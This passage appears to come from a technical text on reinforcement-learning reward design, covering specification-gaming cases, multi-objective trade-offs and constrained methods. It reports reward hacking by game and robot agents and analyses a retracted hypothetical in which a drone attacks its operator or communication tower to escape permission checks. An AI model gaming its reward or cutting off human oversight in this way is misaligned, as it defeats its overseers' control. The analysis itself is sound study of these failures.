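The evidence for this case is thin. The account in ChinAI, a newsletter, relies on a Chinese media article and a video by one of the designers. It gives the number of training iterations as 20,000, but not how many wolves the designers trained or how many learned to crash. The designer blamed the crashing on too little training, and the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep. If the rewards stayed the same, a wolf that was good at hunting would already have scored higher by hunting than by crashing.

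*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which presents a teaching tool, reproduces this ambiguity in a grid small enough for exact calculation. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives 10 points, each earlier step costs 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A pit only four steps away also ends the episode. If falling into the pit gives R points, the pit is the better destination when

−0.1(1 + γ + γ²) + γ³R > 6.38,

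where 6.38 is the value of walking to the goal. The threshold is R = 7.774.

| Reward for the pit | Value of going to the pit | Value of going to the goal | Training runs that learned to enter the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | 10 of 10 |

When the pit gave a reward of 20, the agents that jumped into it were correctly maximising a bad reward function. When it gave 5, jumping was a mistake, which the agents made because the nearby pit kept ending their episodes before they could find the goal. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, and the researchers say they at first misread the second as reward hacking. More exploration would fix the agents with the 5-point pit but make those with the 20-point pit more certain to jump. The wolf seems to have made the same kind of mistake as the agents with the 5-point pit.

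### Intermediate rewards that never run out

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

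A reward that the agent can collect repeatedly works like a survival bonus, so the same threshold applies. If circling earns an average of ρ per step, a boat at the finish line should cross it only if finishing earns more than ρ/(1 − γ).

If each target is worth 1 point and the boat hits all three every 60 steps, then ρ is 0.05. Finishing must then be worth more than 5 points at γ = 0.99 and more than 50 at γ = 0.999.

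Krakovna and colleagues classify the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that isn't potential-based, so it wasn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such anecdotes from machine learning, argues that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. Whether a set of weights is safe can therefore depend on the map.

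Dharna and colleagues include an account from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create a set of StarCraft II battles for training teams of agents. The agents received rewards for damaging their enemies' health or shields. Some enemies regrow their shields, and the agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage the shields again.

Let X be the value of finishing an enemy off now, s the reward for destroying a regrown shield, L the number of steps the agent waits for it and q the risk of dying in the meantime. If the agent collects s at the start of each cycle, another round is worthwhile when

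s > X(1 − γᴸ(1 − q)).

With γ = 0.99, a 20-step wait and no risk of dying, s only has to exceed 18% of X. A 10% risk of dying raises this threshold to 26%. If one more round is worthwhile, so is the next, because the agent faces the same choice again. Subtracting the reward when the shield regrows would remove the incentive, just as giving back the kill reward did for the arena agent.

Rewarding kills can be enough to keep an agent from pursuing the task if new opponents keep arriving. In NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents so rarely manage this that they are usually trained on the game score, which also counts kills, gold and progress downwards. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition camped on the early levels and killed monsters there. If camping is worth V and descending adds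 a risk q of death, descending is worthwhile only if it brings more than about qV in additional reward. A steady supply of easy kills raises V, which makes the agent less likely to descend.

### A reward of 0.003

A reward that looks negligible can distract an agent from its task. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, trained agents for a three-against-three skating game in which a team has to carry a ball past a series of checkpoints before it can score. Each point scored earned a reward of 2, and each checkpoint earned 0.05 times its number. To encourage skating on the arena's walls, they added a reward for the player with the ball, which rose with height to a maximum of 0.003. The agents soon unlearned scoring and skated on the walls instead.

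Training episodes ended with a goal, which also ended the income from the wall. Scoring one point is then better than skating at full height forever only if 2 > w/(1 − γ), where w is the wall reward per decision. The agents made one decision for every 15 updates of the game's physics, so w depends on how often the code paid the reward:

| Wall reward paid | w | Value of skating forever at γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.999 |
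|---|---|---|---|
| Once per decision | 0.003 | 0.3 | 3 |
| At every physics update | 0.045 | 4.5 | 45 |

In three of the four cases, an agent in front of an open goal gets more reward by staying on the wall. In the fourth, scoring is worth more if the agent can do it within about 190 decisions, so a skilled team should still play the game. A beginner might stay on the wall, because the reward there is immediate, while a goal requires a long sequence of correct moves. Iskander and colleagues stress that the reward was immediate, but also describe the training as technically successful because the agents maximised their reward.

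An extra reward for passing the ball led to the same failure. After the researchers removed both extra rewards and rewarded only checkpoints and points scored, the agents still consistently learned to wall-skate and coordinate passes, because doing so helped their teams win. The designers already rewarded winning, so they didn't need to reward style separately.

### Agents that hide or stall

In the same project, large penalties for the other team's rewards made agents timid. Whenever one team earned a reward, the other received a penalty equal to that reward times a multiplier m. With m = 1, the agents played defensively and never tried for goals worth several points, which require extra laps with the ball. With m = 0.5, they often tried for these goals and also defended well. With no penalty, they learned to score them very quickly but took longer to learn to defend well.

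A simplified choice illustrates why. Suppose a team can score 1 point now or skate another lap and score 2, but loses the ball on that lap with probability q, after which its opponents score 1. The extra lap is worthwhile when 2(1 − q) − mq > 1, or

**q < 1 / (2 + m).**

The team accepts a risk of up to 50% with no penalty, 40% when the multiplier m is 0.5, and 33% when m is 1. Iskander and colleagues used the multiplier to produce opponents of different difficulty, so the agents' caution was a failure only if the designer wanted bold opponents.

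Other agents stop moving altogether. *Sight Over Site* (2025) trained a robot to reach a point from which it could inspect a target. The robot received a reward at each step for facing the target, and the same penalty whether it collided or ran out of time. It learned to stand still and face the target. If the facing reward is o per step, H steps remain and the penalty is P, standing still earns oH − P without discounting, while crashing immediately earns −P. A robot that expects to crash as soon as it moves therefore does better by standing still, despite the penalty for running out of time. The researchers added another penalty for staying in nearly the same place for more than three steps.

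*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards movement to discourage its robot car from freezing. The car has to get out of a dead end and receives 500 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. At each step, it also earns its speed plus its rate of turning, in either direction, and a bonus for driving towards the exit. The car could exploit this by driving back and forth or turning continually, which also earns the movement reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal is still better if endless movement earns less than 5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.999, that limit falls to 0.5.

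A pause button would give the arena agent an even simpler way to stall. If the agent could pause the game forever without penalty, pausing would be worth 0, just like waiting in safety. With M = 100 and a 20% chance of success, the agent should then pause whenever the terminal penalty exceeds 25. Raising the penalty further would make attempting the task worth even less, so the designer would have to penalize elapsed time or remove the button.

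Timid play can also come from early training. In Pommerman, players place bombs that can kill them as well as their opponents. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) calculates that an agent that places a bomb and then moves at random kills itself about 40% of the time, so it may learn to use bombs late or never. Suppose one bomb in 20 earns a reward K, dying brings a penalty D, and nothing else affects the reward. A beginner then gains on average from placing a bomb only when 0.05K > 0.4D, or K > 8D. A skilled player rarely dies this way, so a much smaller K is enough. Keeping K high enough for a beginner throughout training could therefore make the agent reckless once it becomes skilled.

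### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023, a story spread widely about a US Air Force drone that attacked its operator in a simulation. It came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's report of the talk, quoted in Willison (2023), the drone had to destroy missile sites but needed a human's permission for each attack. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone then learned it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower instead.

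Hamilton and the Air Force say no such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The origin of that thought experiment remains unclear. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. The story is not evidence of how trained agents behave, but the reward weights it assumes are easy to reconstruct.

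Suppose that the drone earns K for each of n missile sites it destroys, the operator refuses permission with probability v, and the drone can attack freely once the operator is gone. Obeying earns n(1 − v)K, and killing the operator earns nK − D, where D is now the penalty for that killing. The attack pays when

**D < nvK.**

With 10 sites worth 10 points each and a 30% chance of refusal, the drone loses 30 points to refusals on average, so a penalty D of 50 is large enough. With 20 sites it loses 60 points, and the same penalty is too small. Destroying the tower carries no penalty, so the drone gains 30 or 60 points by doing it, however large D is.

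The designer could add a penalty for attacking the tower, and then for every other way of cutting the connection. A better solution is to give the reward K only for sites that the operator has approved. Silencing the operator would then reduce the drone's return to zero, although the drone would still gain from misleading the operator into approving more attacks. The story also depends on a training simulation in which the drone could attack its own side and continue without orders. Otherwise, the drone could not have learned that doing so increased its return.

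### What reweighting can fix

If the intended behaviour does better than an exploit on at least one term in the reward, a large enough weight on that term will rank the intended behaviour higher. If it does no better on any term, no set of positive weights can rank it above the exploit.

| Exploit | Where the intended behaviour does better | Did the reward include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skating on walls in Roller Champions | Points scored | Yes |
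| Dying to replay level 1 in Road Runner | Lives kept | Only after the researchers added a penalty |
| Circling in CoastRunners | Finishing the race | Not directly |
| Destroying the tower in the drone story | Staying in contact with the operator | No |

A missing term is mathematically the same as a term with a weight of zero, but the designer has to think of it and find a way to measure it before giving it any other weight. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Multiplying the reward by 10 would have changed nothing, because the reward didn't include the position of the blue block.

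*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* compared a larger weight with a new term. Its simulated robot arm had to reach a goal past two pillars that it couldn't observe, and lost 0.2 for every step it spent inside one. Such a penalty is the same at 1 millimetre from a pillar as at 50, while a longer path costs time, so the arm learned to pass very close. The researchers then tested it with pillars whose radius was 55 millimetres instead of the 30 used in training:

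| Reward | Clearance in training conditions | Safe successes with the thickest pillars |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 18.0% |
| Penalty of 0.2, plus penalties for coming close to a pillar or going above it | 47.9 mm | 89.4% |

Removing only the penalty for closeness eliminated the benefit, so the missing term was the distance to the pillars. The comparison used 10 training runs for each of the larger penalties and 30 for the other two rewards. The researchers can't rule out that an even larger collision penalty would work, but they warn that it might outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. The new term made the arm's path about 19% longer.

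Exploits of simulator bugs are harder to fix by changing the reward weights, because they may achieve exactly what the reward measures. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent inside a neural network's simulation of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs, which wouldn't have worked in the real game. A higher reward for survival would only have encouraged this, so the simulation needed correcting instead.

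The line between a bad reward and a faulty environment is blurry. In early StarCraft experiments, rewards rose as expected, but the agents had only learned to run outside the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well. The researchers responded by changing the boundary. Dharna and colleagues remark that the case would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving instead. In a hide-and-seek game without boundaries, hiders learned to run away forever, so researchers added both walls and a penalty for leaving the play area.

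A penalty is a weaker remedy than a boundary if the agent can still gain more than it loses by breaking the rule. A boundary that works makes breaking the rule impossible, whatever the reward weights. However, an agent outside a simulator may have options that no designer can remove, and Krakovna and colleagues argue that agents can exploit false assumptions about the real world just as they can exploit simulator bugs.

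It's unclear from these cases how often badly weighted rewards cause trouble, since researchers mostly record exploits they find by accident. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a more controlled test in a small world where the gap between the written reward and the true objective is known from the start. Researchers can then measure exactly how much a remedy helps, but only against a loophole they already knew about.

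## What a weighted sum of objectives cannot express

A large enough weight on the right objective will make the intended behaviour outscore any single exploit that does worse on that objective. But there may be two exploits, each better than the intended behaviour on a different objective. Raising a weight so that the intended behaviour outscores one exploit makes it harder to outscore the other, and sometimes no choice of weights lets it outscore both.

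Suppose that the arena agent now has to deliver its package and then return to the entrance, so it can complete its mission and still die on the way back. It has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Mission success | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95% | 50% |
| Balanced | 70% | 70% |
| Cautious | 50% | 95% |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All three policies are on it, because each step down the table raises survival and lowers success.

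A weighted sum that gives success a weight of w and survival a weight of 1 − w produces these scores:

- bold: 0.50 + 0.45w
- balanced: 0.70
- cautious: 0.95 − 0.45w

No value of w, the weight on completing the task, makes the balanced policy the best of the three. It scores higher than the bold policy only when w is below 0.44, and higher than the cautious policy only when w is above 0.56. At w = 0.5, where the higher of the bold and cautious scores is at its lowest, both policies score 0.725 and the balanced policy scores less.

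Rewards for events have the same limitation. Without discounting, a mission reward M and a terminal penalty D produce the same ranking of policies as the weight w = M/(M + D). The agent is cautious and survives 95% of its missions when M = 49 and D = 51, but it is bold and survives half of them when M = 51 and D = 49. No values of M and D make the balanced policy the best.

On a graph of success against survival, the balanced policy lies just inside the straight line between the other two, which makes the front concave there. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours policies in concave parts of the front. A policy just outside the line can be selected, but only by a narrow range of weights. If the balanced policy scored 73% on both objectives, it would be the best choice only for w between 0.489 and 0.511.

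### Tossing a coin between the extremes

An agent could toss a coin before each mission to choose between the bold policy and the cautious one. It would average 72.5% on each objective, which is better than the balanced policy does on either. The balanced policy is therefore not on the Pareto front if the agent can randomise.

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that the set of average results an agent can achieve is convex (it has no dents) if the agent may use any randomised policy. Their proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length. They note that the analysis differs substantially for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation.

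A weighted sum is still a poor way to specify this compromise. As in Massiani and colleagues' example with a safe and a fatal action, the even mixture ties with both extremes at w = 0.5, and one of the extremes is strictly better at any other w.

A designer may also prefer the balanced policy to the coin toss. If the agent carries a passenger instead of a package, that passenger's risk of losing the agent on the way is either 50% or 5%, depending on the coin toss, while the balanced policy has a 30% risk on every mission. After an accident, the operator would have to explain that the agent took the dangerous route because of a coin toss.

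### Rules that can favour a compromise

A designer who rules out coin tosses can still get the balanced policy by replacing the weighted sum with a different rule. The table shows the results of several such rules on the same averages, with the coin toss for comparison.

| Rule | Bold | Balanced | Cautious | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.725 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
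| Survival of at least 65%, then most success | Fails | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Largest shortfall from 95% (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Sum of square roots | 1.682 | 1.673 | 1.682 | 1.703 |
| Product | 0.475 | 0.490 | 0.475 | 0.526 |

**Lexicographic ordering** compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If survival comes first and the task second, the cautious policy wins. But a policy that survived 95.1% of missions and succeeded in only 10% would beat it, because an extra 0.1 percentage points of survival outweighs any loss of success.

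Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, which is true when survival can take any value between 0 and 1. But with finitely many policies, a penalty above the earlier threshold of ΔR/ΔP produces the same ranking as the lexicographic order. In this example, D would have to exceed 400 times M to make the agent give up 40 points of success for that 0.1-point gain in survival.

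A weighted sum can approximate a lexicographic order more easily when the top objective is all or nothing. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents with an answer score between 0 and 1 plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding useful material. A fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one, but a partly correct answer can outrank a more correct one. For example, a score of 0.6 with the full bonus beats a score of 0.8 without it. Likewise, a terminal penalty larger than everything else the arena agent can earn ranks every episode it survives above every episode in which it dies, although the agent's break-even risk stays above zero.

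**Thresholded ordering** treats all policies above a chosen level of survival as equally safe, so tiny gains in survival above that level don't affect the choice. With a threshold of 65%, the bold policy fails, and the balanced policy is chosen over the cautious one because it succeeds more often. With a threshold of 75%, only the cautious policy passes.

An agent that applies this rule separately at every decision can waste the risk it is allowed to take. Suppose that it requires a 70% chance of survival and meets two dangers in a row, each with a safe way round and a shortcut that is fatal 30% of the time. At the second danger, the shortcut just meets the requirement, so the agent takes it. Taking the first shortcut as well would lower the total chance of survival to 49%, so the agent goes round the first danger, even if that shortcut would have helped the mission far more. Limiting the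 probability of death over the whole episode avoids this.

**Chebyshev distance** (also spelled Tchebycheff) is a policy's largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value on any objective. The best value here is 95% for both objectives. Each extreme policy falls short by 45 points on one objective, while the balanced policy falls short by 25 on both. By this measure, the balanced policy is the best of the three as long as neither objective has more than 64% of the total weight.

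Counting only the largest shortfall ignores improvements elsewhere, so a policy that falls short by 25 and 10 points ties with one that falls short by 25 and 25. Li and colleagues use a smooth version that breaks such ties. Apart from a small constant, it is

μ log Σ exp(λᵢ × shortfallᵢ / μ),

where λᵢ is the weight on objective i and μ sets the amount of smoothing. They prove that varying the weights reaches every Pareto-optimal policy among those that meet the safety limits, but the proof relies on randomised policies. If the arena agent has only its three fixed policies, the smoothing matters. With both weights at 0.5, the balanced policy is the best at μ = 0.1, but the extremes beat it at μ = 1, because heavy smoothing makes the formula behave like a weighted sum.

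Concave utilities give less credit for each further gain, so raising survival from 50% to 60% counts for more than raising it from 85% to 95%. They favour the balanced policy only if the curve bends enough. The sum of the square roots of success and survival still favours the extremes, but the product of the two, which is equivalent to the sum of their logarithms, favours the balanced policy.

The coin toss does at least as well as the balanced policy under every rule in the table, because it has better averages on both objectives and the rules depend only on averages.

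### Averages and single outcomes

The averages leave out whether success and survival happen in the same episode. Suppose that the missions of the three policies end as follows:

| Policy | Delivers and returns | Delivers, then dies | Returns without delivering | Dies without delivering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 50% | 45% | 0% | 5% |
| Balanced | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Cautious | 50% | 0% | 45% | 5% |
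| Coin toss | 50% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 5% |

These figures match the earlier averages. If the designer needs the agent to deliver and come back, the balanced policy does both in 70% of missions, and every other policy does so in 50%. The coin toss looks good on average because it combines the successes of its bold missions with the survivals of its cautious ones, but a success in one mission does not make up for a death in another.

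The designer therefore has to decide whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging. If utility is again the product of the two objectives, each scored 1 or 0 per episode, the utility of the average outcome is 0.526 for the coin toss and 0.490 for the balanced policy. The average utility is the share of missions with both a delivery and a return, which is 0.5 for the coin toss and 0.7 for the balanced policy. Hayes and colleagues, in their guide to multi-objective problems, call the first criterion "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". The first may suit an operator who runs thousands of cheap drones and cares about the totals, while the second suits a passenger, or anyone with only one mission to run.

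The choice also determines whether an ordinary reward can express the objective. To maximise the share of missions in which the agent both delivers and returns, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the agent returns after delivering, provided that the agent's observations include whether it has delivered. No weights on success and survival alone would have the same effect, so the reward needs a new term for the combination. The utility of an average is harder to express as a reward, because the outcome of one episode doesn't reveal the average over all of them.

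### Whether one reward is enough

These limits bear on a wider dispute about whether a single number can represent everything an agent should pursue. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It says that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-averse and risk-seeking preferences. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game, −1 for losing and 0 until then. AlphaZero learned to play safe when ahead, although its reward included no weight on caution.

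Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward is sufficient for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but dispute that it is sufficient in general. Apart from the concave parts of the front and lexicographic orders, they make three main arguments:

- Animals pursue food, water, safety and social contact through separate mechanisms, and the value of each depends on the animal's state. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but the animals it produces have many objectives.
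- An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. An agent that has only ever observed the total has no basis for doing so.
- Maximising one number without limit is dangerous, and an agent that keeps its objectives separate can explain which trade-off led to a bad decision.

The evolutionary argument could also support the other side, since a single criterion eventually produced agents that balance many needs. Vamplew and colleagues reply that an artificial agent would have to restructure itself to do the same, so designing the objectives explicitly is more practical. The two papers also address partly different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether some reward would give rise to intelligent abilities, including a sense of when to be careful. A designer who wants the arena agent to strike a particular balance needs a reward that produces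 exactly that balance, and AlphaZero's success doesn't show that such a reward always exists.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when one does. They start from a designer's preferences between possible histories of an agent, including gambles between histories, and prove that a single reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

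- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which may depend on the step but not on the futures.

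The reward in this theorem depends only on the latest step, and the discount factor may vary from step to step.

Continuity requires some probability of death at which the designer is indifferent between the agent staying safe and attempting a delivery that ends in either success or death. A designer who puts survival strictly first would choose the attempt at zero risk and refuse it at any higher risk, so no such probability exists and no reward can represent the preference.

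Minimum requirements can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small constrained problem. The arena policies also show this. With a survival threshold of 65%, the designer prefers the balanced policy to the bold one, which falls below the threshold. Suppose each is then mixed half and half with the cautious policy. The balanced mixture has 60% success and 82.5% survival, and the bold mixture has 72.5% of each. Both meet the threshold, so the designer now prefers the bold mixture for its higher success rate.

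A weighted sum of objectives cannot express some goals because they link choices made at different times. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot express some tasks, and it gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task can be expressed. Suppose the arena agent passes through two rooms and should fight in exactly one of them, no matter which. A reward that makes both acceptable plans optimal has to make fighting and sneaking equally good in each room, so fighting in both rooms is just as good as fighting in one. A reward can express this goal if the state records what the agent did in the first room.

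Memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Its designer scores it by its average total reward minus a multiple of the variance. If that multiple is above 2, the agent should always choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can't do this unless it remembers the first reward.

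*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights the assumption that all outcomes can be compared. A designer who can't say whether a lost robot is worse than a failed rescue does not thereby consider them equally bad, but a reward function must either rank one above the other or score them equally.

Both sides can accept the theorem and still disagree about whether reasonable goals meet its conditions. Giving survival strict priority seems a poor counterexample, since few designers would cancel every mission to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Minimum requirements are a better counterexample. Safety rules often take this form, and a designer who must guarantee 65% survival has good reason to reject the bold policy on its own but accept it as part of a safer mixture.

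### Policies that take the weights as an input

An agent can also learn many trade-offs at once if its policy receives the reward weights as an extra input and training varies them. A user can then change the agent's behaviour by changing the reward weights, without retraining it.

*Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2016) describes an early example, an agent that plays Doom. At each step, a neural network predicts how each action would change the agent's ammunition, health and number of kills, up to 32 steps ahead. The agent multiplies the predictions by the current weights and takes the action with the highest total. The researchers trained one version with fixed weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, one with random weights between 0 and 1, and one with random weights between −1 and 1. They tested each version with several sets of weights. The table gives average health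 and kills at the end of episodes, which lasted one minute or until the agent died.

| Test weights (ammunition, health, kills) | Trained on fixed weights | Trained on 0 to 1 | Trained on −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 97.0 health, 33.6 kills | 96.9 health, 31.5 kills | 94.3 health, 28.9 kills |
| 0, 0, 1 | −3.7 health, 11.5 kills | 30.0 health, 20.6 kills | 70.9 health, 24.6 kills |
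| 0, 1, 0 | 2.7 health, 2.6 kills | 77.8 health, 6.6 kills | 69.6 health, 7.9 kills |
| 1, 1, −1 | −2.0 health, 0.0 kills | 4.4 health, 0.2 kills | 83.6 health, 0.0 kills |

The flexible agents did almost as well on the standard weights as the agent trained only on those weights. They did less well on weights outside their training range. Only the agent trained with negative weights could follow the pacifist instruction in the last row and stay healthy.

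Putting all the weight on kills led to fewer kills in every version, probably because the agent looks only 32 steps ahead, which is less than four seconds. Health and ammunition lead to kills after that, so an agent that ignores them uses them up too freely. Their weights partly substitute for the continuation value V, which this agent doesn't estimate. Weighting health alone also reduced health, perhaps because monsters left alive keep attacking. Some of the decline may simply be because the agent rarely trained with weights close to zero for two measurements at once.

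*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a four-legged robot that carries two loose boxes on its back. The robot's policy takes two weights that add up to 1, one for moving well and one for keeping the boxes steady. In simulation, payload weights from 0.4 to 1 produced a range of non-dominated behaviours. Four separately trained policies with fixed weights came close to part of that range, so a single training run produced trade-offs that would otherwise have taken several runs, although it used twice the computing hardware.

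With payload weights below 0.4, the robot often dropped the boxes and scored worse on both objectives, including movement. This is probably because the rules for ending an episode differed between training and testing. During training, the robot could keep walking after a drop with only a one-off penalty, so the policy learned to treat a drop as a minor loss. In the test, a drop ended the episode, and the robot earned no further movement reward.

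Namura and colleagues then trained a second network to adjust the weights about 12 times a second. For one slope, it set the payload weight to about 0.5–0.7 as the robot started on flat ground, 0.8 uphill and 0.9 downhill. With this network, a real robot succeeded in 85% of 80 trials, compared with 67.5% for a fixed-weight policy. In simulation, the advantage over that policy was smaller, and the best constant weight for each condition, chosen with hindsight, achieved 73.8%, compared with 69.9% for the network. Adjusting the weights automatically may therefore help mainly by removing the need to search for good ones.

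In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) express all objectives in money. Their simulated truck earns €4.41 for completing a 3-kilometre trip and loses €1,000 for a collision. The driver costs €50 an hour and energy costs €0.50 per kilowatt-hour. They tested one trained policy with 500 sets of weights. On an empty road, the successful trips ranged from 19 metres per second, where energy cost €1.63 and the driver cost €2.20, to 23 metres per second, where energy cost €2.35 and the driver cost €1.80.

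Under two of the non-dominated policies on the empty road, the truck never arrived. It drove at less than 2 metres per second until time ran out, which used almost no energy. These policies still count as non-dominated because the comparison covers only energy and driver costs, and no successful trip used so little energy. A truck that crashes early also has low costs, so Pathare and colleagues excluded every policy that had a collision. But they ran only five episodes per set of weights, and a policy that crashes on 10% of trips would complete five episodes without a collision 59% of the time.

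All three systems combine their objectives with a weighted sum, so no setting of the weights will produce a policy like the balanced one. The weights also change how much collision risk the system accepts to save time. Saving €0.40 of the driver's time justifies an extra collision risk of 0.04% with equal weights, but 4% with a weight of 0.01 on safety and 0.99 on the driver's time. For this reason, Li and colleagues warn that treating safety as one more weighted objective doesn't guarantee it. Pathare and colleagues' truck has a separate filter that blocks lane changes when the gaps in traffic are too small, whatever the weights. When they removed it, fewer of the policies on the front were free of collisions.

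## Limiting the probability of death instead of penalising it

A designer may know how much risk is acceptable without knowing how many points a death should cost. The designer can then leave the terminal penalty out of the reward and set a limit δ on the probability of death:

maximise E[task reward] subject to P(death) ≤ δ.

A constrained Markov decision process counts one or more costs separately from the reward and limits the expected total of each. If dying has a cost of 1 and nothing else does, the expected total cost is the probability of death. This only holds without discounting. At γ = 0.99, a death after 200 steps would count as 0.13, so a limit of 0.1 on the expected discounted cost could allow far more than 10% of episodes to end in death.

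### A death penalty that tunes itself

The most common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method. It trains the agent on its task reward minus λ for each death, and adjusts the multiplier λ after every batch of episodes:

**λ ← max(0, λ + η(p − δ)).**

Here p is the share of episodes that ended in death and η is a step size. λ rises when the agent dies more often than the limit allows and falls when it dies less often. While λ is fixed, the agent solves an ordinary problem with a terminal penalty of D = λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

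A limit on the probability of death still caps the risk when the other rewards change, whereas the risk an agent accepts under a fixed penalty depends on those rewards. In an earlier example, the arena agent chose how closely to pass an opponent. A path with a risk q of death earned an extra 10√q, and a penalty of 50 led the agent to accept a 1% risk. A limit of 1% leads to the same choice, with λ settling at 50. If the extra reward doubled to 20√q, an agent with the fixed penalty would accept a 4% risk. With the limit, λ would rise to 100 and the risk would stay at 1%.

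If the limit δ is zero, p − δ can never be negative, so this update rule raises the multiplier after every death and never lowers it. ROSARL's comparison with constrained methods used a limit of zero.

### When no penalty produces the right risk

In the example above, the agent could adjust its risk smoothly, so each limit had a matching penalty. Suppose instead that the agent has only two policies. With the aggressive policy it earns a reward of 10 and dies in 40% of episodes, and with the cautious policy it earns 4 and dies in 5%. The limit on the probability of death is 10%.

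| Penalty for death (λ) | Aggressive | Cautious | Resulting death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **6.0** | 3.5 | 40% |
| 17.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 | Anything from 5% to 40% |
| 25 | 0 | **2.75** | 5% |

The two policies tie when 10 − 0.4λ = 4 − 0.05λ, or λ = 6/0.35 ≈ 17.14. Below that penalty the agent prefers the aggressive policy and dies 40% of the time, and above it the agent prefers the cautious policy and dies 5% of the time. To meet the 10% limit exactly, it has to use the aggressive policy one time in seven, since (1/7) × 40% + (6/7) × 5% = 10%. It then earns 4.86 on average, compared with 4 if it is always cautious. At the tie, every mixture of the two policies has the same penalised return, so the penalty doesn't favour this mixture over any other, as in Massiani and colleagues' example with a safe and a fatal action.

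The update rule produces the right mixture only as an average over time. With a step size of 10 and λ starting at 0, each aggressive batch raises λ by 3 and each cautious batch lowers it by 0.5. If the agent always switches immediately to the better policy, λ reaches 18 in six updates. The agent soon settles into a cycle of one aggressive batch followed by six cautious ones. Its average death rate is then 10%, but it never has a policy with that death rate. A designer who stops training at a random point in the cycle has a one in seven chance of getting the aggressive policy.

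Real agents also need time to relearn after λ changes, which makes the swings larger. If the agent in the example needed ten updates to switch, λ would swing between about 12 and 47, and the agent would alternate between runs of roughly 12 aggressive batches and 70 cautious ones.

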